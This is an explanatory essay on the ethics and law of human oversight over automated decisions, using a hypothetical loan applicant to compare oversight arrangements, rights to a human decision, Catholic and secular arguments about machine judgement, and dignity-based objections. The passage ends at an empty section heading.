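# Human control over machine decisions and the ethics of delegating choices to automated systems

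## What does it mean to hand a decision to a machine?

Human control over machine decisions is a subject in ethics, law and public policy. It concerns which decisions about people an institution may leave to an automated system, and what part a person must keep in those it automates. These systems decide, or help decide, who gets a welfare benefit, a job interview, a diagnosis or a loan. Many use machine learning, but the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy watchdog for EU institutions, also counts systems that run on fixed, hand-written rules in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025).

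The legal demand for human control is older than most of the technology. In 1978 France banned basing certain decisions about human conduct solely on automated profiling, as the international lawyer Yuval Shany recounts in *From digital rights to international human rights* (2023). Versions of the rule have since spread to EU law, several US states, China and an African Union convention. Lawmakers who favour it cite arbitrary results, discrimination, a lack of accountability, and the indignity of being judged without a hearing by something without empathy. Critics reply that human officials are also biased and hard to understand, and that a machine may make fewer mistakes.

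The two sides often have quite different arrangements in mind when they talk about "leaving a decision to a machine." A hypothetical loan application shows how these arrangements differ.

### One loan, five arrangements

Anna, a self-employed florist, asks her bank for €15,000 to buy a van. Her income swings with the wedding season, and two years ago she missed two repayments on an earlier loan while she was in hospital. The bank could handle her application in any of these ways:

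| Arrangement | Who sets the criteria | Who weighs the case | Who can change the result | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person decides alone | The bank's lending policy and the loan officer's judgement | The officer | The officer or a superior | The officer and the bank |
| A person decides with a score | The same, plus the designers of the score | The officer, with the score in view | The officer or a superior | The officer and the bank |
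| A machine decides, a person approves | The designers, and the managers who set the cut-off | The system calculates; the officer checks | The officer, before the letter goes out | The officer on paper, and the bank |
| A machine decides, a person may step in | The designers and managers | The system calculates | A supervisor, if something prompts a look | The bank, and the supervisor for what a careful watch would have caught |
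| A machine decides alone | The designers and managers | The system calculates | Nobody, unless the bank reopens the case | The bank |

In the first arrangement, the officer follows the bank's lending policy, which sets criteria such as how much to lend against a given income. But the officer can phone Anna, hear about the hospital, and decide what the missed repayments mean.

Then the bank adds a score. Giovanni Grandi and Teresa Scantamburlo explain how such a score is produced in their chapter of Fossa, Schiaffonati and Tamburrini's *Automi e persone*, an Italian introduction to the ethics of AI and robotics. A programmer collects records of past customers, each with a list of attributes (regularity of payments, outstanding debts) and a label such as "unreliable". The algorithm adjusts the coefficients of a formula until the formula's predictions differ as little as possible from the labels.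 For a new customer, the formula gives a class, or a number to compare with a threshold. They add that this output usually reaches a professional as a recommendation. This is decision support, meaning a system's score or recommendation that a person is free to follow or reject.

Anna's officer is still free to decide, but the missed repayments now count twice, once in the file and once in a number that leaves out the hospital. The EDPS argues that if the officer accepts the number mainly because a machine produced it, the decision is in effect automated. Some authors call this "quasi-automation". The EDPS gives the example of the Harm Assessment Risk Tool, which police in Durham, England, deployed in 2017 to sort suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers still made the final decision on custody or rehabilitation, but they frequently followed the tool.

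In the third arrangement, the system first outputs "refuse", and the officer then clicks to release the letter. European regulators do not consider a click enough to make this a human decision. *WP29 releases guidelines on profiling under the GDPR*, a summary by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that rubber-stamping does not count and that the reviewer needs "the authority and competence to change the decision".

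In the fourth, letters go out automatically while a supervisor watches refusal rates and complaints and may pull a case. The supervisor is more likely to catch a fault that affects hundreds of applicants at once than a single misread hospital stay. Nobody opens Anna's file, because nothing about her refusal looks unusual from the outside.

The last arrangement is a solely automated decision, which is a decision about a person in which no human takes a real part. The *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017), from the Article 29 Working Party, then the joint advisory body of the EU's data protection authorities, illustrates the boundary with two online loans. In one, a human decides whether to lend based on a machine-produced profile. In the other, an algorithm decides and the applicant receives the answer without any prior and meaningful human assessment. Anna's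 second and fifth arrangements match these two examples. Her third can fall on either side of the boundary, depending on what the officer does before clicking.

### In the loop, on the loop, in command

Human oversight is a general term for arrangements that let a person monitor a system, intervene in it or stop it. The European Data Protection Supervisor focuses on oversight while a system is in use, because a person can then still act before the output takes effect.

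Writers usually classify oversight by the person's role. A person in the loop takes part in each decision, like the officer in the second and third arrangements. A person on the loop supervises and can step in, as in the fourth. A person in command sets the aims and decides whether to use the system at all. In Anna's bank that is the board, which can be in command of any of the five arrangements, including the one in which no employee sees her name. The European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body, called for this last kind of control in *Artificial Intelligence*, where its rapporteur Catelijne Muller said that people should be in command of "if, when and how AI is used".

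The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* name all three as ways to achieve oversight, but people use the labels loosely. *Human Agency and Oversight*, an online reference entry, describes "in the loop" as a capability for human intervention in every decision. By that definition, a supervisor who could open any file but opens none is in the loop, whereas the stricter definition would place the same supervisor only "on the loop".

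A sharper test asks what the person's input can change. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, borrow an idea from computability theory, the oracle machine: a program that pauses at certain points, puts a question to an outside source, and carries on with the answer. Here the outside source is a human being. A question counts as real only if different answers can lead to different results. This gives them three setups:

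- **Trivial monitoring.** The system asks no real question, and the person can only let it run or stop it.
- **Endpoint action.** The system asks one real question at the end, and the answer is the output.
- **Involved interaction.** The system asks several real questions along the way and calculates between them.

The difference matters to Anna because an officer who can only stop the process can block a wrong refusal but can't give her the loan. If the officer can choose between refusing, lending and lending less, Anna may get her van. If the system asks early on whether illness explains her missed repayments, the calculation will include her hospital stay. A person can answer a fixed series of twenty yes-or-no questions. A single choice from a list at the end could in theory replace them, but the list would contain about a million combinations (2 to the power of 20), too many for a person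 to read through.

Chiodo and colleagues favour involved interaction but acknowledge what they call an unavoidable trade-off between explanation and responsibility. The person learns something about what the system is doing from each question, but the longer the exchange, the harder it becomes to tell whose input produced the result. A bank could ease this trade-off by rerunning the calculation with one answer changed, though that stops working once later questions depend on earlier answers.

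### Making, reversing and answering for a decision

"A human must stay in control" can mean that a person must make the decision, that a person must be able to reverse it, or that a person must answer for it. People who assert one of these often think they have asserted all three, but each can be true without the others.

If the bank's rules make the officer's word final, a person makes the decision and nobody can reverse it. If a machine refuses Anna but a complaints desk can overturn the refusal, a person can still reverse the decision even though no person made it. A law could also hold a bank director accountable for every refusal the system sends out overnight, although the director has read none of them and, by morning, some applicants have lost the purchase they wanted to finance.

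A rule can also require a person to make only some of the decisions. *AllotNet* (2026), a proposed model for allocating humanitarian aid, lets the system rank applicants and build a queue for human review but forbids it to reject anyone on its own. A person must therefore make any refusal, where a mistake would deprive someone of aid. The rule is attractive, but if the aid runs out before the reviewers reach the end of the queue, a low rank has the same effect as a rejection.

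Being able to reverse a machine's decision helps less when the harm comes quickly. The EDPS gives the example of a system that selects people for arrest and search. An officer may review the evidence and release a suspect, but only after the arrest has happened.

The demand that someone answer for a decision is the easiest to meet on paper, because an institution can always name somebody, whether or not that person deserves the blame.

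### Three forms of a right to a human decision

A right to a human decision turns these demands into a claim that an individual can make. *The right to human decision*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, distinguishes three forms of it: a right to contest a machine's decision before a human reviewer, a right to choose a human decision-maker instead of a machine, and a right to exclude machines entirely from particular kinds of decision.

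A right to contest lets Anna ask for a person to reconsider her loan application after the system refuses it, while a right to opt out lets her ask for a person at the start. Under exclusion, no bank may let a machine decide loans like hers, whether or not she minds. The first two depend on Anna knowing that a machine is involved, and people do not always know. She does not have to do anything under exclusion, but she also loses the fast automated answer she might have preferred.

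Lawmakers have moved from one form to another. Shany notes that the French law of 1978 was a ban, which the EU directive of 1995 turned into an individual opt-out. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's current data protection law, combines elements of several forms. Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, finds a much older example in the United States, the criminal defendant's right to a jury, which is an exclusion under this scheme.

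A right to contest lets people get a machine's decision reversed, but the machine still decides first. Letting people opt out of the automated system, or excluding machines from the decision, puts a person in charge of it. None of these three measures determines who is accountable for the result.

All of them also assume that one can tell a human decision from a machine one. In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020) finds no general justification for such a right and doubts that any decision is purely a machine's. People choose the type of model, pick and label the data it learns from, and maintain it. Read literally, then, a ban on decisions with no human element would ban nothing. Human decisions can also be partly automated, since an officer who follows a score is relying on a chain of automated inferences. Huq argues that the right has content only if it requires human judgement after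 the machine has classified the particular person.

That helps with simple cases but is harder to apply to newer designs. In *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), a person and an AI system assess a case independently. If they agree, their decision stands; otherwise, a second person breaks the tie. Across six datasets, this performed better than human-only strategies at lower cost, and at least one human explicitly approves every final decision. Suppose the officer and the system both refuse Anna a loan. The decision looks human because a person judged her case and refused her. But if the system had approved the loan, a second officer would have read her file and might have lent her the money.

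An outsider can rarely find out which kind of decision it was. Anna's refusal letter would carry the same signature whether the officer spent two seconds or an hour on her file. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), a legal analysis, calls it almost impossible to prove from outside that a human actually made a decision, and adds that the law is unclear about how much human involvement it requires.

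### What the designers settled beforehand

People made much of the decision about Anna before she applied. Grandi and Scantamburlo compare a model to a map, which always leaves something out, so a map of a city's museums may omit the bars. Somebody at the bank or a supplier chose the model's attributes and included no field for illness. Somebody also decided what "unreliable" means, and defining it as one missed payment would have produced a different model from defining it as three months of arrears or a loss to the bank. The data are also incomplete, because the bank has no record of whether the people it turned away would have repaid.

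Someone also has to choose the cut-off for refusing a loan. Suppose 100 of 1,000 applicants would default. A strict cut-off stops 80 of them but also refuses 180 people who would have repaid. A looser one stops 50 and wrongly refuses 45. With the looser cut-off, the bank makes 30 more bad loans and wrongly refuses 135 fewer people. Which is better depends on how much a wrongful refusal matters compared with a default, and someone has to decide that. The bank's accounts show only the defaults.

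The choice of what a system measures can determine a decision even when a person gives the final approval. Schools in Washington, DC, used a tool called IMPACT to score teachers by their students' progress on standardised tests. According to accounts that Grandi and Scantamburlo cite, teachers who scored below a threshold lost their jobs, including some whom families and colleagues valued. Having a person approve each dismissal would not have changed what the tool measured.

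All of this can happen without a machine. The officer in Anna's first arrangement also works under a written lending policy that fixes the criteria in advance. But the officer can see that a case does not fit the policy and take it to a superior, while a model with no field for illness processes Anna like any other applicant. Designers can return some of these early choices to people. *AllotNet* has people set the weight for each consideration and keeps the weights readable, so that a reviewer can ask why one applicant ranks above another. Whoever builds the model still chooses which considerations get a weight.

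## Can a machine decide, or only choose?

The bank's model turns Anna's missed repayments into a number and compares it with a cut-off. Several Catholic and Italian writers argue that this is not a decision about her, because deciding requires a kind of judgement that machines lack. Pope Francis made this argument to G7 leaders at Borgo Egnazia, in southern Italy, in June 2024.

In his address, published in the Vatican's *Participation of the Holy Father Francis in the G7 at Borgo Egnazia* (2024), Francis grants that a machine can make a "technical choice" among several possibilities, using either well-defined criteria or statistical inference. People also choose, but they can decide too, which requires a practical evaluation. Francis links this to wisdom, the *phronesis* of Greek philosophy. Aristotle used the term for practical wisdom, the ability to see what a particular situation calls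 for, which people get more from experience than from learning rules. Francis concludes that decision-making "must always be left to the human person".

Francis's example is software that helps judges decide whether a prisoner may serve a sentence at home. It estimates the likelihood of another offence from categories such as the type of crime, behaviour in prison, ethnic origin, education and credit rating, and an old unpaid parking fine can count against the prisoner. Francis objects that these categories can carry prejudices. He also thinks a machine cannot take into account that people keep developing and can surprise us.

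The distinction between choosing and deciding matters more than which word is used for which activity. Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, drew a similar distinction in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), but with the terms swapped. In his usage, computers decide, because deciding is a calculation that someone can program, while people choose, because choosing takes judgement. Both versions hold that calculation and judgement are different activities, and that some questions about people need judgement. The objection that "of course computers make decisions" does not by itself contradict either version.

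The Italian philosopher Cristiano Calì (2022) argues in *Algoritmi e processo decisionale* that the distinction between deciding and choosing loses its meaning here, since a choice is just the act of will in which a decision ends. For Calì, the difference between people and algorithms is that people weigh their options before they choose, while for an algorithm the weighing already is the choice. Anna's loan officer can add up everything against her, hesitate, and lend her the money anyway. Once the model has calculated a risk above the cut-off, it has nothing left to settle. An engineer could add a second program to review the first, but the second program's result would settle the matter in the same way.

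Calì also points out that an algorithm can shape a decision that a person makes. Netflix picks perhaps 30 titles out of thousands, and the viewer chooses freely among those 30 without seeing the rest. Calì thinks this usually helps the viewer, but hinders when the selection pushes someone in only one direction. If the bank's system passed only promising applications to the officer, the officer would exercise real judgement on those but would never see Anna's.

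### Algor-ethics and the Rome Call

Francis's argument owes a good deal to Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who teaches the ethics of technology at the Pontifical Gregorian University in Rome. Benanti published *La condizione tecno-umana* ("The techno-human condition") in 2016, and Francis used the same phrase in his G7 address. In 2018 Benanti published *Le macchine sapienti*, on artificial intelligence and human decisions, which Calì describes as the first book in Italian to deal almost entirely with the ethics of intelligent machines.

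Benanti's best-known term is "algor-ethics" (*algoretica*), which means building ethical criteria and human control into algorithmic systems. In *Artificial intelligence. Paolo Benanti*, an interview with the Italian Catholic news agency SIR, he argues that because the values behind a machine's decisions are numerical, ethical values need to be converted into a form that a machine can process, with tables of values, principles and norms "translated into the language of machines".

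Benanti reconciles coded ethics with the claim that machines cannot decide by making the machine uncertain, so that a person is still needed. In doubtful cases, the machine asks a human being to validate its decision, and the two look for the best solution together. This resembles the involved interaction that Chiodo and colleagues favour, in which a system puts real questions to a person as it works.

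The proposal depends on the machine identifying which cases are uncertain. Suppose the bank's system consults an officer whenever it puts the chance of default between 40 and 60 per cent. If the missed repayments raise Anna's estimate to 75 per cent, the system doesn't consult anyone, and no officer learns about the hospital. The system can flag only uncertainty that shows up in its data, and the data leave out the fact that matters in Anna's case. The bank would have to let her question the estimate herself.

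Francis had adopted the term by November 2019, and in 2020 the Rome Call for AI Ethics turned the idea into a public pledge. Catholic Review's *Artificial intelligence must not hurt the most vulnerable, pope says* names the president of Microsoft and a vice president of IBM among the first signatories. Calì lists the pledge's six principles as transparency, inclusion, responsibility, impartiality, reliability, and security and privacy. Companies can sign such a list without giving up much. A system that refused Anna with no human involved could arguably satisfy all six principles, provided it worked well and somebody at the bank answered for it.

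In January 2023, representatives of the three Abrahamic religions signed the Rome Call at the Vatican. According to L'Osservatore Romano's *The life and future of a human being must not be left…* (2023), Francis told the participants that it was unacceptable to entrust the decision about someone's life and future to an algorithm. He supported algor-ethics, which aims to improve the choices machines make, but he also wanted some choices kept from machines altogether. He did not say exactly which decisions each position covers.

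### Conscience, mercy and alignment

The Vatican's departments for doctrine and for culture and education gave the argument a fuller foundation in *Antiqua et Nova* (2025). They argue that "intelligence" means different things in people and machines. Engineers judge a machine's intelligence by its outputs, as in the Turing test, which a machine passes if a person cannot tell its behaviour from a human's. Human intelligence belongs to the whole person and grows through a body, emotions, relationships and a personal history of moral formation.

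The note makes two claims about machines that are easy to confuse. It says that AI is confined to a logical-mathematical framework with inherent limitations, which would apply to any future system. It also says that AI "cannot currently replicate moral discernment", and "currently" leaves open that a later system might. The note departs from Francis's vocabulary when it describes AI as "making decisions" from quantitative data.

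Pope Leo XIV then devoted an encyclical, a papal letter on matters of teaching, to the subject. He signed it on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of Leo XIII's encyclical *Rerum Novarum*, according to the Vatican's announcement, *Encyclical Letter "Magnifica Humanitas" of Pope Leo XIV* (2026). *Magnifica Humanitas: A comprehensive reading*, a commentary on ecumenism.net, stresses that the encyclical has more authority than *Antiqua et Nova*, a note by Vatican departments, because it carries the full weight of Catholic social teaching.

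Paragraphs 97 to 107 of the encyclical, which treat AI systems as having no conscience, apply the argument to ordinary civil decisions about work, credit and access to services. Anna's loan is a credit decision of this kind. The encyclical expresses concern that such decisions may leave no room for mercy or for the hope that people change.

That phrase goes back to Francis, who used it in March 2023 when he addressed the Minerva Dialogues, a yearly meeting in Rome of technologists, lawyers, philosophers and church officials. In *Address of His Holiness Pope Francis to Participants in the "Minerva Dialogues"* (2023), quoted in part by the Philippine news site Interaksyon, he urged caution about "delegating judgments to algorithms" that process data on people's makeup and past behaviour. He added that nobody should use a person's past to deny them the opportunity to change, and that algorithms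 should not exclude compassion, mercy or forgiveness.

Part of this objection is weaker than it sounds, because a risk score can allow for people changing. If seventy of a hundred prisoners with identical records will reoffend, a score of 70 per cent already accounts for the thirty who will not. The score cannot identify those thirty, but neither can a judge who reads only the same file. The judge can, however, meet a prisoner and learn something that the file omits. The judge can also give a prisoner a chance against the odds. That is a decision about how to treat the prisoner, not a forecast, and being trusted sometimes helps a person become trustworthy.

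A prison service could imitate this by raising the cut-off, or by releasing one high-risk applicant in ten at random, and just as many people might go home. But it would be a quota, and nobody would have considered a particular prisoner and thought that this one should have another chance. It is harder to say whether the released prisoner would mind the difference.

The encyclical also holds that "alignment", the effort to make an AI system's behaviour match human values, is not enough on its own. One reason, drawn from the rest of the Catholic argument, is that a system that has learned to produce merciful decisions has no conscience with which to notice that its idea of mercy is wrong for a particular case. Alignment also leaves open whose values the system should match. Francis told the G7 that technology always includes the worldview of those who developed it, and gives some people power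 to act while preventing others from acting. If the bank aligned its model perfectly with the bank's own values, Anna would still have had no say in those values.

### The argument in steps

Stripped of its settings, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Some decisions about people require practical wisdom, a judgement about what matters in the particular case that no criteria fixed beforehand can replace.
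2. A machine works only by applying criteria or statistical inference to data.
3. Nothing that works only in that way can have practical wisdom.
4. Whoever makes a decision that requires practical wisdom should have it.
5. So no machine should make these decisions.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. It covers only decisions that need practical wisdom, whereas Francis told the G7 that decision-making must *always* be left to people. He can say "always" because he defines a decision as something that needs wisdom, but somebody still has to work out which of a bank's or ministry's daily acts are decisions in that sense.

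### Can moral judgement be put into rules?

Filippo Pianca, of the Catholic University of the Sacred Heart, doubts that a machine can decide. His *Oltre l'algoritmo* (2022) criticises "artificial morality", a project to build computers and robots that reason and act morally. Colin Allen and Wendell Wallach, two of its main advocates, argue that computers increasingly work too fast for people to check each action, so the software must do some of the moral checking itself. Wallach has suggested that a computer, free of emotions, desires and prejudices, could be a perfect moral reasoner, and others have imagined robots as "moral saints".

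In Pianca's view, all this assumes that someone can define ethics as a procedure. In practice, engineers supply criteria such as transparency, predictability and fairness. "Ethical" then means little more than "works safely and as intended". An algorithm can be good in that sense without being ethically good. The bank's model may predict defaults exactly as its designers hoped and still be unfair to Anna.

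But the claim that no procedure captures moral judgement doesn't support Pianca's argument enough. Machine learning has succeeded at tasks whose rules nobody can write down, such as recognising faces or producing text. If people can recognise a fair or merciful decision without being able to define one, a system might learn to do the same from examples. Calì quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who sees no reason to presume that algorithms will never surpass the average person in ethics too.

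Francis's remark that AI can examine only realities "formalised in numerical terms" has a similar weakness. Computers do work only on numbers internally, but they can convert text, speech and pictures into numbers, so the restriction excludes much less than it seems to. The score in Anna's file has no field for illness, but a language model can read her letter about her stay in hospital and explain why the stay bears on the missed repayments.

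The remaining objection concerns unfamiliar cases. A system that learns from past decisions may go wrong when a case resembles none of them, which is when people most need practical wisdom. How often this happens depends on the system and the task, and human officials also misjudge unfamiliar cases. The objection has therefore changed from a claim that machines cannot handle such cases to a claim that a particular machine does not yet handle them well enough, which is a question of evidence.

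### Does it matter that the machine feels nothing?

Pianca also argues that computers lack a lived body, consciousness, intentions and values of their own, so whatever they "decide" is not a decision *for them*. The model that refuses Anna has nothing at stake and will never regret it. This argument does not depend on how well computers perform. Calì asks a related question about the basis on which an AI system would choose, other than calculating the best result, since it has no character, preferences or inclinations.

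Calì sees a difficulty with this, since people seldom calculate carefully before acting either. They also don't reliably know their own reasons. Calì notes that a person can nearly always give some account of a decision, even if it is only "I wanted to because I wanted to", but cites psychological experiments in which people invented the account afterwards. An officer who turned Anna down out of irritation might sincerely blame her cash flow.

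Inner experience seems irrelevant to many decisions. A patient with a tumour wants whoever or whatever reads the scan to find it, and has little reason to ask whether the reader was worried. Indifference can even be an advantage, because a system does not get tired late in the afternoon or take a dislike to anyone.

Some acts depend on who performs them. A computer can cancel a debt, but it probably cannot forgive one, because only someone who could have held the debt against the debtor can forgive it. Pardons, apologies and moral condemnation are similar. So is a criminal sentence, at least in part, because it expresses blame as well as setting a prison term.

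Anna's loan is a weaker case, because she wants the van and is not asking the bank to forgive her. The encyclical applies the argument to credit too, but this works only if someone who understands what a refusal would mean for her is more likely to notice a bad one. That may well be true, but it is a claim about how well people perform, which researchers can test. If a machine noticed more bad refusals than the loan officers did, that would count against it.

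### What about officials who only apply rules?

Much official work calls for no practical wisdom. A clerk who issues free bus passes to residents over 70, for example, checks an address and a date of birth. In Francis's terms this is a technical choice, even though a person makes it, so the argument gives no reason against automating it.

It also casts doubt on some decisions that people nominally make. An officer who issues the system's refusals without reading them has practical wisdom but does not use it. Francis acknowledges this when he warns that courts that use risk software may "de facto" give the machine the last word.

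A defender can reply that even the bus-pass clerk can use some judgement. If an elderly refugee has no birth certificate, the clerk can see that the rule was not written with such people in mind and look for other proof of age. This reply emphasises the capacity to notice an exception, but the clerk also needs the authority to make one. If a manager forbids exceptions, the refugee gets no more help from the clerk than from a machine.

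Calì's account of a case against the delivery company Deliveroo shows how much can depend on the rule itself. A labour court in Bologna found that the company's algorithm, known as Frank, discriminated. Frank rated riders by performance without distinguishing those who stayed away for trivial reasons from those whose orders fell through. A human dispatcher told to rate riders the same way, with no discretion, would have treated them just as badly. Commentators remarked at the time that Frank only applied the directives it had received.

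Luciano Floridi, an Italian philosopher of information on whom Calì draws, suggests a way to keep the argument without requiring a person in every decision. He calls AI an *agere sine intelligere*, acting without understanding. In his view, people should keep the power to choose which decisions they make themselves, and may delegate the others for good reasons such as efficiency, as long as they can take them back. They then use practical wisdom in deciding what to delegate. A council could let a machine decide who gets bus passes, keep eviction decisions for people, and later change either arrangement. This is close to having a person in command, and it has the same drawback for Anna, because the board may have chosen the system very wisely without anyone applying practical wisdom to her case.

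Calì is less sure that the word "agency" suits machines. Terms such as autonomy, freedom and responsibility were developed to describe human beings, and Calì asks whether they keep their meaning when applied to machines. He would rather write a new ethics for artificial "agency" than extend the existing one, and he leaves open whether machines have any agency at all.

### Does the argument need its theology?

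Some of the argument in *Antiqua et Nova* clearly depends on religious belief, because it treats human intelligence as part of how God made people in his image and places the freedom of the will in the soul. Someone who doesn't share those beliefs can still accept that people learn judgement through a body, other people and a life of their own. The idea of phronesis, or practical wisdom, comes from pagan philosophy, and Weizenbaum reached a similar conclusion without appealing to revelation.

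A secular version may not hold permanently. If judgement consists of abilities, such as noticing what matters in a case, then a machine that showed those abilities would have judgement. Weizenbaum's conclusion was provisional for this reason. He argued that since nobody yet knew how to make computers wise, people ought not yet to give them tasks that demand wisdom. The theological version would still hold if such a machine existed, because it rests on what a person is and not on what a person can do better than a machine.

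However, even if only people have souls, it doesn't follow that deciding about a van requires one. To show that it does, believers need something like the fourth premise above, that whoever makes a decision should have the wisdom it requires, and they have to defend that premise in the same way as everyone else.

Pianca offers a different kind of secular reason, based on how delegation affects the people who delegate. It comes from Günther Anders, a German philosopher who wrote in the 1950s of "Promethean shame", people's feeling of inferiority to the machines they made. Pianca thinks this shame has become moral. People see themselves as imprecise and unreliable judges, take the machine as their model, and come to think of moral reasoning as efficient calculation. They also start to shift responsibility to the machine with phrases like "the computer said so", which some researchers call agency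 laundering.

This account of why people want moral machines is speculative. A bank may automate its loan decisions to save money rather than out of shame, and Allen and Wallach's reason was speed. The warning about hiding behind the computer is more concrete, and it would apply even if the computer made good decisions.

### Ethics as a decoy

In *L'«etica» come specchietto per le allodole* (roughly, "'Ethics' as a decoy"), the political philosopher Daniela Tafani (2023) argues that much of the debate about making AI ethical serves to avoid legal regulation. She accuses large technology companies of funding "AI ethics" to make self-regulation look plausible, which she calls cultural capture. Unlike lobbying to change a particular rule, cultural capture gets regulators and the public to start from the industry's view of the problem, so they ask how to design a system fairly and never whether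 anyone should build it. Tafani repeats a comparison with tobacco companies paying for and directing research on reducing the effects of smoking.

She does not discuss the Rome Call, but it is open to the same suspicion because Microsoft and IBM were among its first signatories. The suspicion applies less to Francis's own argument. A company's endorsement does not make an idea false, and Francis told the G7 that the responsibility lay with politics, so he was not arguing for self-regulation.

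Tafani argues that the systems do not do what their sellers promise, an objection that has little to do with practical wisdom. They sort people into classes and assume that each person will behave like the rest of the class. A young offender is more likely to reoffend than an old one, partly because the young have more years left in which to do it, but no one would think that a good reason to keep the younger one in prison. A job applicant may lose points because a video shows a white wall behind them instead of a bookcase.

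A lender that uses scores to rank applicants well will lose less money over thousands of loans. Tafani writes that predicting an individual's future actions has no scientific basis, which goes too far if she means that scores carry no information. Her claim is stronger when applied to Anna alone, because Anna's score shows only how people with similar records have behaved. Loan officers also put people into classes ("florist", "self-employed"), but Anna can argue with an officer who does so.

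Francis asks for "proper human control" over what AI programs choose. Tafani also distrusts this usual remedy. Drawing on the researcher Ben Green, she replies that putting a person beside an inscrutable system mostly helps to legitimise it, because that person has no basis for correcting the output.

Tafani turns instead to a proposal by legal scholars Frank Pasquale and Gianclaudio Malgieri to make high-risk AI systems illegal by default. Before using one, a company would have to justify it by showing, among other things, that its decisions were accurate, fair and lawful. In areas such as justice, health, education and finance, Tafani would also require explicit models with variables that people can interpret. A bank that scored Anna with a short published formula, and could defend every item in it, might therefore meet Tafani's demands, but it would not meet Francis's, because the choice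 would still be technical and nobody would have asked about the hospital.

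## Does being judged by a machine violate a person's dignity?

Suppose the bank's system refuses Anna the loan, and every experienced officer who later reads her full file, including her hospital stay, agrees with the refusal. According to the dignity argument, the bank may still have wronged her by the way it reached its decision. Christine Susienka defends this claim for high-stakes decisions in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (*Philosophy of AI*, 2026).

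The claim that being judged by a machine violates a person's dignity is vague, because "dignity" has several meanings. Huq cites a 2011 survey that found US Supreme Court justices using the word in five senses, and quotes Schopenhauer, who called it the shibboleth of "perplexed and empty-headed moralists". In arguments about machines, an appeal to dignity can express at least four complaints: that the institution treats a person as a thing, that it judges them by group statistics, that it denies them reasons and a hearing, or that no other person recognises them. These complaints need different remedies, and some apply equally to a human clerk with a form.

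### From Kant to the German census

The usual starting point is Immanuel Kant's formula of humanity, which forbids treating a person merely as a means and requires always treating them as an end as well. The word "merely" matters because people use each other all the time, as Anna does when she uses the bank to get a van.

Kant's account of dignity changed. *On the Dignity of Man in Kant* (von der Pfordten, 2009) points out that the *Groundwork* of 1785 ties dignity to self-legislation, the capacity to give oneself the moral law that one obeys. Dignity consists in being an end in oneself only in the later *Doctrine of Virtue*. Faced with an automated refusal, Anna would object on the later account that the bank uses her as a tool, while on the earlier one she might object that she cannot see herself as a co-author of a rule that nobody will show her.

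The German constitution opens by declaring human dignity inviolable. In 1956 the jurist Günter Dürig turned this into a test, now known as the object formula, under which the state violates dignity when it makes a person the object of a state procedure. Von der Pfordten notes that Dürig never refers to Kant when interpreting dignity, though lawyers often present the formula as Kant's. Taken literally, the test would rule out most public administration, since every taxpayer is the object of a tax assessment.

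Germany's Federal Constitutional Court (1969) used a narrower version, in which the state may not treat a person as a "mere object". The authorities had fined a woman in Bavaria 100 marks for refusing to answer a compulsory survey of 60 questions. The case concerned the questions about holidays, such as where people had gone, how they had travelled and what kind of place they had stayed in. The judges wrote that the state would violate dignity if it claimed the power to register and catalogue someone's entire personality, even in anonymous statistics. They added that a modern industrial state must respect limits to administrative "depersonalisation". But they upheld the survey because holiday travel was not part of the intimate sphere.

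In the next major dispute over a census, the Federal Constitutional Court (1983) remarked that automatic data processing had changed how people saw such surveys, and that even law-abiding citizens were worried. It again found that the census did not catalogue people's personalities in a way that would violate their dignity.

Both rulings concern what the state may collect. German writers have since extended the worry to automated decisions. Buchner's essay on Article 22 of the GDPR, *Mensch versus Maschine*, describes a fear that people become mere objects of computer programs when they look for housing, credit or work.

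### Does the bank treat Anna as a thing?

A model has no attitude to Anna, so it can't treat her as a thing or as a person. If anyone treats her as a thing, it is the bank's managers, who may see her as a source of interest payments whichever of the five arrangements they choose. A loan officer on commission may see her the same way. Kant's formula allows this as long as the bank also respects her as someone with purposes of her own. An automated lender can do that, for instance by stating the terms honestly and leaving her free to go elsewhere.

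The 1969 ruling suggests the more precise question of how much information the institution gathers about a person. A model that uses a dozen entries about Anna's debts and repayments does not come close to cataloguing her personality. A lender that also searched her messages, movements and shopping would come much closer, and this would be objectionable even if its conclusions about her were right.

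Clerks with card indexes could do the same thing, only more slowly. Anna would need a limit on the data, because neither an explanation of the result nor an appeal to a person who reads the same catalogue would help her. Understood this way, the object formula strongly supports privacy law but gives rather little support to a requirement that a human decide.

### Judging one person by the records of others

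Another complaint is that the machine never assesses the individual. Susienka writes, "I deserve a judgment about my case, not a report about people like me".

An example shows why this can wrong someone even when the result is correct. A ticket inspector learns that 95 of the 100 passengers in a carriage have no ticket, and fines one passenger without asking to see a ticket. That passenger very probably deserves the fine, but even a passenger who has no ticket can fairly object that the inspector didn't check.

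It is harder to say what checking a prediction would mean. Suppose that of 1,000 past customers who missed two repayments, 300 later defaulted, so the model puts Anna's risk at 30 per cent. The bank adds a field for illness and finds that, of the 50 who missed their repayments because they were in hospital, only 5 defaulted. Anna's estimated risk drops to 10 per cent, which is a better estimate but is still based on what other people did. The officer who hears about the hospital reasons in much the same way, from a general belief that people who fall behind through illness usually catch up.

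Individual judgement therefore can't mean judgement without generalisations. Susienka adds that probabilities give no information about an individual case. This goes too far, in the same way as Tafani's claim about prediction. A more modest demand is that the decision-maker look for evidence about the particular person and let them say which facts make their case different. The officer could ask to see Anna's bookings for next summer, which is equivalent to asking for the ticket.

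A clerk who subtracts 20 points for each missed repayment does not meet that demand either. An explanation does not resolve the complaint, because "95 of the 100 passengers had no ticket" explains the fine and the complaint still stands. An appeal can resolve it if the reviewer considers new evidence about Anna, and an automated system that asked her for such evidence might resolve it too.

Some classifications are insulting no matter how much evidence supports them. Critics of an algorithm for Austria's public employment service objected that it lowered jobseekers' scores for being women, whether or not women ended up with less help. Orwat, in *Algorithmische Differenzierung und Diskriminierung aus Sicht der Menschenwürde*, connects this kind of discrimination with dignity, arguing that anti-discrimination law should also protect people's freedom to develop their personality. But an official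 who lowered the scores by hand for the same reason would insult women just as much.

### Reasons and a hearing

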